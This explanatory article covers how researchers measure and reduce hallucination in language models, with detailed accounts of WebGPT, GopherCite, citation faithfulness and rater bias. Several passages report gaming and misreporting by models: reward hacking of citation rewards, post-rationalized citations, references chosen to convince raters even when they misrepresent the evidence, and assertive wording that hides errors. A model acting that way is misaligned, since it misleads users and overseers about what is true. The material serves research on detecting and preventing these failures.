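# Reducing hallucination with human feedback on factuality and evidence-based post-editing

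## What counts as a factual error, and how error rates are computed

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from a huge body of text which words are likely to follow others. They write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

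Models hallucinate partly for statistical reasons. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises its expected score.

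Developers can reduce such errors in two broad ways. They can train the model on judgments from people or automatic checkers about whether its statements are true or backed by evidence. Or they can leave the model unchanged and edit its finished answer using documents found by a search, which is called post-editing. Developers report the success of both approaches as a lower error rate, but that rate can depend a good deal on how it is computed.

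### False statements and unsupported ones

The simplest definition of a hallucination, used in OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, is a plausible statement that isn't true. Another common definition is text that isn't grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. A sentence can be a hallucination under one definition but not the other. Bang, Ji and colleagues argue for the second definition in *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark from Meta. They imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. In the reverse case, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer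 "Paris" would then be a hallucination even though the Games did take place there.

Checking a model's output against a supplied document is easier than checking it against facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the FDA rejected it. Anyone with the article can spot the error, but there is no single document to consult when checking whether a model has made up a bookshop in Hong Kong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition of hallucination shifted as models moved from set tasks to open-ended writing. The definition determines what a benchmark measures, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which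 kinds of error it counts.

For open-ended answers, most checkers look for evidence in Wikipedia or on the web and determine whether it supports the statement. Because sources conflict, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) deliberately designed *FActScore* to score a statement against a source that users trust, without claiming that the statement is true in general. Huang and Chen (2024) give the same caveat about their own checker in *FactAlign*.

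The share of claims that are unsupported can be much larger than the share shown to be false. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. A checker with only two labels counts the inconclusive claims as unsupported, along with the false ones. When Song and colleagues opened the full web pages and searched again for 15 of the inconclusive claims, they confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and could not settle the remaining 13. The rate of unsupported claims will therefore often overstate the rate of false ones, though it can also miss false claims that a mistaken web page supports.

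### How a checker turns an answer into a score

Long answers often mix correct and incorrect information, even within a sentence. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences had both supported and unsupported ones. Evaluators therefore split each answer into claims, which are single checkable statements (Min and colleagues call them atomic facts). In the automatic version, a language model extracts the claims, a search retrieves evidence for each, and a model labels each claim based on the evidence. The score is the share of claims in each answer that are supported, averaged over all answers.

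FActScore is the first of the three procedures that most later work relies on. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. One set of annotators split each biography into claims, starting from a model's proposed split, and another set checked every claim against English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. For each model tested, the best variant of this method came within two points of the human score, although it was less reliable on individual claims. Every claim has the same weight, and the average excludes refusals.

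FActScore checks claims against the subject's own page, so it can mark true claims as unsupported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's doesn't. Splitting the text into separate claims causes a second problem, because a claim that begins "The film was directed by" no longer identifies the film.

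SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, extracts claims using FActScore's method, rewrites each one so that it can stand alone, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs five Google searches and decides whether the results support the claim. Zhao and colleagues found that this took nearly 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer when the steps ran one after another.

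Song and colleagues argue that much of an answer can't be checked. They found SAFE extracting claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their procedure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the time, place and other details needed to pin it down, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. The extracting model is given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore uses each claim as a search query, and a model labels the claim from up to ten results. Annotators preferred VeriScore's extracted claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. In a small test, 58% of the claims that SAFE's relevance filter discarded were relevant. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

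| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it extracts | Every statement | Every statement, rewritten to stand alone, minus those judged irrelevant | Verifiable statements only |
| Where it looks | Wikipedia, normally the subject's page | Google, five searches per claim | Google, one search per claim |
| What it reports | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

In all three, a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing for it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several reasons to distrust small differences in these scores.

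### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them. Factual precision is

P = S/T.

Precision alone has an obvious hole. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which scores explanations of motor races against the timing data supplied to the model, notes that one safe fact earns a perfect 1.0. Hence the second quantity, recall at a budget K, where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer:

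R = min(1, S/K).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. When an answer has no supported claims, F1@K is zero.

K is a convention, and papers set it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims per answer across all the models they test (26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chat prompts). *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. Huang and Chen use 100, and their printed recall formula also counts unsupported claims, so under that formula an invented claim raises recall as much as a true one. None of these versions measures whether the answer covers the facts that matter. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of relevant facts drawn from retrieved documents. With the racing data, this list can be complete, so true recall can be computed. A checker can also separate claims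 the racing data contradict from claims they cannot settle.

Now a worked case. A user asks about the Ostrey Viaduct, a bridge invented for the purpose, and the answer makes ten claims.

| Claim | Checker's label | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| It is a railway bridge | Supported | True |
| It has eleven arches | Supported | True |
| It is sandstone | Supported | True |
| Work began in 1868 | Supported | True |
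| It opened in 1874 | Unsupported | False (1872) |
| James Corrie was the engineer | Supported | True |
| Corrie also designed the town's harbour | Unsupported | True, but no retrieved page mentions it |
| It is 41 metres high | Unsupported | False (31 metres) |
| It carries one track | Supported | True |
| Passenger trains stopped in 1964 | Supported | True |

Precision is 7/10, or 0.70. With K at 14, recall is 7/14, or 0.50, and F1@14 is 0.58. The claim-level error rate is 30% if every unsupported claim counts as an error and 20% if only the false ones do.

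The response-level rate is the share of answers in a set that contain at least one wrong claim. Suppose the viaduct answer, which has three errors if unsupported claims count as wrong, is one of ten answers with ten claims each, and the other nine have no errors. The claim-level rate is then 3% and the response-level rate is 10%. If the three errors were spread over three answers, the claim-level rate would still be 3%, but the response-level rate would be 30%. The response-level rate also tends to rise with answer length. If errors fell at random on 3% of claims, an answer with n claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% for ten claims and 60% for thirty. Real errors cluster by subject. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

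The error rate also depends on how results are averaged. FActScore computes precision for each answer and then averages those scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the percentage of wrong claims across all responses, which gives long answers more weight. For the viaduct answer and a two-claim answer with no errors, precision is 85% by the first method and 75% by the second.

### Three ways the rate can fall

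An error rate can fall because someone corrected the false claims, because the answer omitted them, or because the model declined to answer. Only correction necessarily gives the reader more correct information. The viaduct answer appears again below, with a mild and a drastic example of omission.

| Version of the answer | T | S | Precision | F1@14 | Claim-level error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
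| Original | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 30% |
| Three supported claims replace the unsupported ones | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0% |
| The three unsupported claims go | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Only "It is a railway bridge" remains | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0% |
| The model declines | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | no claims to count |

A repaired answer and one with most of its claims deleted can have the same value in the last column. F1@K can distinguish them, within limits, because it penalizes missing claims. Even the repaired answer lost a true claim, the one about the harbour, because the checker found no evidence for it. Padding can also lower the claim-level error rate. Adding ten easy true claims to the original answer would halve the rate to 15% without correcting any mistakes.

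Shortening responses lowers measured error in practice. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of the facts it produces most reliably.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how declining to answer affects the error rate. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions on which an answer can be right, wrong or missing. The model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The share of right answers fell slightly, from 24% to 22%, so the newer model made fewer errors because it was selective about which questions it declined, not because it could answer more of them. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got about 36%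 wrong and only 12% right.

### Relative reductions

A fall in the error rate from 50% to 20% and a fall from 5% to 2% are both relative reductions of 60%, but the first leaves an average of one error in every five claims and the second leaves one in every fifty.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of claims with errors was 26% smaller for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, on prompts representative of ChatGPT use. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the shares as 12.9% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for gpt-5-main. It also shows that gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 compared with 6.8. Together, these figures imply that wrong claims fell from about 1.0 per response to 0.6.

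In the same comparison, the response-level error rate, which counts only major errors, fell 44%, from 20.6% to 11.6%. This is not directly comparable to the 26% reduction in the claim-level rate, which also includes minor errors. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI counts any factual error at both levels and reports a reduction of roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of prompts. OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty and warns that the rates do not describe ordinary use.

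### The training methods

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, uses no labels for true and false. Methods that try to add these labels afterwards build on four basic techniques.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with an answer worth imitating. Training uses only these good answers, adjusting the model's internal weights to make them more probable, word by word. If the answers are full of facts the model never learned, they may train it to assert things it hasn't learned. FLAME, one method that Amatya and colleagues examine, therefore uses the model's own answers as the examples for factual prompts.

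In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual form, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The raters' judgment affects the language model only through these scores. If raters like confident and detailed answers, the reward model learns to score confidence and detail highly, whether or not the answer is true.

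Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on a fixed collection of answer pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. For a pair in which A is preferred to B, DPO minimizes −log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. For factuality, a developer can sample several answers to a prompt, score them with an automatic checker, and pair a high scorer with a low one. Huang and Chen use a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. Both methods are simpler to run than RLHF. Their weakness, as Amatya and colleagues explain, is that the data stay fixed while the model changes, so the training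 answers may become less and less like the model's current output.

On-policy reinforcement learning scores answers written by the current version of the model as it trains. Classic RLHF and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both work this way. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward function scores each of them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If four answers have precision 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.7, so training makes the last more likely and the first less likely, and doesn't push the middle two either way. Then the model writes a new group. The reward can be any computable formula, including S/T, but under S/T alone an answer that makes one safe claim scores higher than nearly every other answer in its group.

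## Training on human ratings of answers that quote their evidence

People judged the answers of the first systems that developers trained for factual accuracy. Checking an answer that comes without evidence takes a long time because the rater has to search for evidence on every claim, and two careful raters may find different pages and disagree. WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) and GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) supplied passages from web pages along with their answers, and raters judged whether the passages supported the answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argue in *WebGPT* that raters can judge support more accurately than truth. Developers can also write clearer instructions for judging support, so raters agree more often and training needs fewer ratings. However, training then rewards answers for being supported, even though a supported answer can be false.

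Both systems used models far weaker than today's, but systems that cite sources still share much of their design.

### WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a list of its past actions. It replies with one command: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop. When it quotes a passage, the browser stores the text with the page's title and domain name. Once browsing ends, the model writes its answer using only the question and the stored passages.

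Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To stop the model from copying answers, the browser hid results from Reddit and Quora, as well as any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

GPT-3 could not use the browser at first, so contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with it, each taking around 15 minutes. The model learned to imitate their commands through supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with references, spending about ten minutes on each pair. In the full procedure, they rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the more useful answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The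 list of things to consider put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the contractors' final choices. If a contractor marked one false claim among ten good ones and preferred the other answer, the model would learn only that this answer lost. The researchers tried teaching the model to predict the more detailed labels too, but its accuracy barely improved. The choices were also noisy. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement.

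The best version of WebGPT researches and answers each question 64 times, then returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-n sampling or rejection sampling, needs no further training of the model, but it multiplies the computation required for every answer.

Nakano and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, which helped less. Compared with a single answer from the imitation-trained model, raters preferred the best of 64 answers 68% of the time and a single answer after reinforcement learning 58% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that 64 attempts visit many more websites, and the reward model can compare the answers using what each attempt found. Combining the two methods added little, probably because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from, and can exploit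 mistakes in the reward model.

Raters preferred the best WebGPT version's answers to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters with much shorter instructions. Beating the contractors matters more, because imitation alone shouldn't take a model past the people it imitates. But preference rates also reflect coherence and usefulness. Nakano and colleagues didn't measure hallucinations on ELI5 directly, because contractors found subtle ones hard to spot.

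WebGPT was tested for truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer is truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. WebGPT's answers were truthful 75% of the time, and both truthful and informative 54% of the time. It beat every version of GPT-3 on both measures. In one false answer, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it quoted an unreliable page and replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

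### GopherCite

WebGPT's raters judged whole answers that could draw on several sources. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) studied a narrower task, in which the model gives a short answer and one quote to back it. The paper's system, GopherCite, is a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The system sends the user's question to Google unchanged and gives the model long extracts from the resulting pages, instead of having it browse.

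Every response follows a template with three slots: a claim, the title of a source document, and a quote from that document. The claim is the whole answer and may be a few sentences long. In one example about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence from the article that describes the character as a talking Great Dane.

The software ensures that quoted text comes from the supplied documents. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary. In the claim slot, GopherCite can choose any token. In the title slot, the software allows only tokens that reproduce the title of a supplied document. In the quote slot, it allows only tokens that continue a passage from those documents, begin another passage or close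 the quote. If a page about the invented Ostrey Viaduct reads "The bridge opened in 1872" and the model has quoted as far as "opened in", it can't continue that passage with 1874, even if 1874 has a higher probability.

This is called constrained sampling. Without it, the model produced verbatim quotes about 75% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The constraint doesn't apply to the claim, so the model could still write that the viaduct opened in 1874 and then quote a sentence that gives 1872, and raters had to catch that mismatch.

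### What the raters judged

Raters saw a question and two responses, each with its claim, quote and page title, and the instructions told them not to look anything up. They answered two questions about each response:

- Is it plausible, meaning a reasonable reply if someone asked this in conversation?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quote is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

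A response can be plausible or supported without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters called this supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain anything. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford. This was plausible, but the quote mentioned only the rugby team, so raters marked it unsupported.

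Raters then chose the response they preferred. If only one response passed both tests, they were instructed to choose it. Otherwise they could consider helpfulness, fluency and how much they had to read.

To find reliable raters, the researchers rated 20 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to 100 crowdworkers. They kept the 24 who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. Further rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human ratings used in training. Screening like this makes ratings more consistent, but it can't correct for problems that the researchers also overlook.

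### From ratings to a trained model

Menick and colleagues generated their training answers with the original Gopher instead of paying people to write them. They showed it a few examples of the format, had it produce tens of thousands of candidates, and asked raters which were good. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 5,151 responses that raters had marked both plausible and supported. They trained for only 60 steps so that the model would learn the format but keep the variety of its original answers.

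The reward model, a smaller Gopher with 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 comparisons. Like the raters, it saw the question, claim and quote but not the rest of the document. It had two tasks, predicting which response raters preferred and predicting whether each response was both supported and plausible. The training loss was the average of the two:

L = ½(L_preference + L_supported-and-plausible).

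The second term, called an auxiliary loss, adds information about whether the responses are acceptable. A preference alone doesn't show this, because one response may win the comparison even if both are bad.

About a sixth of the comparisons came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, which the researchers converted automatically. In some of these, both responses made the same claim, but one quoted real evidence for it and the other quoted random sentences. The reward model therefore had to use the quote to distinguish them.

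The researchers then used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for reranking, the same best-of-n selection as in WebGPT. GopherCite writes up to 64 responses based on different search results and returns the one that scores highest.

Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions with short answers, and 121 from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of responses that a majority of raters considered both plausible and supported.

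| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one response | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one response | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

As with WebGPT, selection helped more than reinforcement learning. Selection raised the supervised model's score on Natural Questions by about 30 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 10. The samples are small, with margins of error of six to eight points, so the order of the top two scores on Natural Questions could easily be due to chance. The dataset's own human answers and evidence scored 83.5%.

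The researchers kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, so the answers were easier to support with evidence than those to most questions on the forum. Even so, raters preferred GopherCite's responses to the Reddit answers only 42.9% of the time. On Natural Questions, raters preferred GopherCite's responses to the dataset's answers 49.5% of the time.

### Declining to answer

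GopherCite also uses the reward model's score to decide when to abstain, returning "I don't know" if its best response scores below a threshold. Developers can change the threshold without retraining. When the system attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of good responses among those it attempted rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score identified weak responses better than the probability that the language model assigned to its own text.

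Abstaining means that fewer users get a good answer. Out of 100 Natural Questions, the system gives about 80 good responses and 20 bad ones when it answers every question, and about 63 good and 7 bad when it can abstain. The 30 responses it withholds therefore include about 17 good ones and 13 bad ones. On ELI5, a larger share of the withheld responses are bad, about 19 out of 30. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. With abstention, 90% of the system's answers are good, compared with 83.5% of the human answers, but the human answers covered every question, and Menick and colleagues didn't test how well people would do if they could also decline.

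### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues provide the best evidence against treating their own scores as measures of truth. They ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA and had people judge the same responses in two ways. In the first, raters answered the usual questions about plausibility and support. In the second, they saw the claim without its quote, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true.

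| | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gopher | not applicable | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite (supervised, best of 16) | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Since 59.3% of the responses passed the first test and only 22.4% were true, at least 36.9% were plausible, supported and false. GopherCite also gave fewer true answers than the original Gopher, partly because it nearly always tried to answer, while Gopher more often gave uninformative replies, which can count as truthful. On the combined measure, the two were about equal.

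When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article containing the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true, but neither the training data nor the quality checks had covered slogans and fiction.

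Clearer instructions would probably help with such cases, but requiring a quote also makes some true answers hard to support. Few pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model can easily find the slogan but has little to quote for a truthful answer. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because there are articles debunking the myth that it's only 10%. Other true statements are hard to support with any short quote. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing the occupations of all of them.

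TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, so the gap between support and truth is probably much smaller on ordinary questions. The scores of 80% and 67% can't be used to measure the gap on those questions, because the raters weren't allowed to check anything beyond the quote. WebGPT scored 75% on TruthfulQA, far above GopherCite's 22.4%. One plausible reason is that WebGPT's training instructions stressed trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. But the two systems also differed in their base models, answer formats and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

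### Whether the quote is the reason for the answer

A quote can support a claim without having played any part in producing it. GopherCite writes the claim first and the quote second, so the probability of a response splits into two factors:

P(claim, quote | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quote | claim, question, documents).

The model can take a claim from what it learned in pretraining and then look for a sentence that agrees with it. Menick and colleagues state that their method doesn't try to ensure the quote reflects the model's reason for the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such citations post-rationalized, and gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. A model that took the answer from the document would produce the same text. Raters see only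 that text, so they rate both responses the same, and training on their ratings can't favour either way of reaching the answer.

WebGPT gathers its quotes before it writes, but a model can still search for passages that fit an answer it already has. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages the model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In a small test on conspiracy theories and misconceptions, WebGPT models tended to be less accurate when the question took a false belief for granted. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, so users may trust them too much.

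Someone checking a single claim may not care whether the model took it from the quoted source or from its training, as long as the quote supports it. The difference matters more if the source changes. Suppose a model learned in training that the Ostrey Viaduct opened in 1872 and cites a page that agrees. If the page's author corrects the date, the model may still answer 1872, because its answer never depended on the page.

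Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to reward this kind of dependence without raters. For a statement r with cited sentences E from a set of documents C, the reward is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The reward is high if the model is still likely to write the statement when given only the cited sentences, and unlikely to write it when those sentences are missing. If the model can already state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the document barely changes how likely it is to do so, and the reward is close to zero.

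Chuang and colleagues kept best-of-n selection but applied it only to the citations, sampling ten sets for each statement. This raised the average citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 77.5. Preference training on the selected citations, followed by another round of selection, raised it to 79.1. The score combines GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supports the statement and whether each citation is relevant. The higher scores therefore show that the citations support the statements better, but they aren't independent evidence that the citations are more faithful.

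Rewarding correct final answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained this way with the models they started from. For the agent Search-R1, the rate of post-rationalization changed by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across four datasets, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. This is unsurprising, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the cited passage produced the sentence.

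### What later systems kept and changed

Recent search agents use much the same browser as WebGPT. The agents that Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained in *Chaining the Evidence* can search the web, open a page and find a keyword on it. The biggest change is that language models now supply the training examples instead of human demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues used 832 examples from GLM-4.6, and Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used about 16,000 from GPT-5. In both projects, language models also replaced human raters in judging answers during reinforcement learning.

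These judges work from checklists, which preserve more detail than WebGPT's single preference. Zhang and colleagues have a model break each question into simple factual statements with the names left blank. The agent earns credit for a statement if it fills in the names, cites pages that support the result, and connects it to the final answer. The total reward is

R = (1 − α)A + αAQ,

where A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the share of statements that earn credit, scaled so that the best attempt in the group gets 1, and α is 0.3. A correct answer with no supporting citations therefore earns 0.7, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well it cites. When Zhang and colleagues also gave wrong answers credit for citations, their smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

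Their results also suggest that rewarding only correctness can weaken citations. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all versions of the larger agent could finish, the version without reinforcement learning supported an average of 6.2 of 10.1 statements. Training on correctness alone lowered this to 5.3, while the combined reward raised it to 6.6.

Rewards for citing sources need protection against reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer, so that an agent can't gain by citing everything it finds. Chuang and colleagues exclude most citations longer than 384 tokens, and they pad some of the rejected training examples with random citations so that the model doesn't just learn to cite more. In DR Tulu, a language model compares the agent's latest answers and adds new criteria as training proceeds. Some of these criteria penalize bad habits, such as copying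 retrieved text word for word into the answer, which makes its citations look precise. Shao and colleagues found similar overall performance when they trained with and without a separate citation reward, so they credit the improvement to the checklists.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its judge model source material for each factual criterion, much as WebGPT and GopherCite gave quotes to human raters. DR Tulu cites specific passages, while commercial research assistants typically link to whole pages, so readers must find the relevant part themselves.

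Later work has followed GopherCite's strict rule about verbatim quotes less consistently. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar template, attaching a document, a segment and a quote to each statement, but its evaluation also accepts quotes that are close to the source in meaning. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trained models to decide whether a document supports or contradicts a statement, without showing them which passages people had marked as evidence. Among responses that cited anything, the share whose quotes were all verbatim rose from 61.8% to 78.0% with the better of two training methods, close to the 75% GopherCite reached without constrained sampling. The other 22% contained at least one altered or invented quote.

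*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) takes the rule further by removing the free-form claim. Its system answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them, so it can't invent a sentence, though it can still choose the wrong passages. The best version scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the passages that researchers had selected, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model tested.

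These systems still use human judgment, though often indirectly. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model for finding the paper that a passage's author cited, so the author's past choice replaces a new rating. Zhang and colleagues had people review 164 of their judge's decisions about whether cited pages supported a statement. The decisions all came from ten of the agent's answers, and the reviewers agreed with 95.1% of them.

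## Errors that raters miss, and feedback that marks them

GopherCite's raters could compare each answer with a quote. In ordinary preference training, raters have no such evidence and may know little about the subject, so they may judge by impression. Their single verdict also covers tone, length and usefulness. A false date may not change that verdict, either because the rater didn't notice it or because the answer was better in other ways.

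### How much a factual error counts

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measures how far overall ratings reflect particular kinds of error. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another checked for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the overall rating from the errors.

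Refusals lowered the rating most. Making false statements or misstating information from the prompt lowered it much less. A model trained on such ratings would often get a higher rating by guessing than by declining to answer, the same incentive Kalai and colleagues found in most tests.

The error labels also had problems. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some responses that a model had written to a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but no more likely than the others to be false. The workers still marked more factual errors in them, probably because a bad first impression influenced their judgment of the facts.

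### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either in an authoritative, persuasive style or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

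| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The experiment had five styles (the other two used simple or complex language), so each of the researchers' figures comes from only about 60 responses. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive responses is much too large to be chance, although the researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

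Raters probably missed errors partly because they spent little time checking. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

A simple calculation shows how missed errors can turn training against the truth. Suppose one of two similar answers contains a false claim. Raters notice it with probability q, and then they always choose the other answer. If they don't notice, they choose the false answer with probability s. The false answer therefore wins with probability

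s(1 − q).

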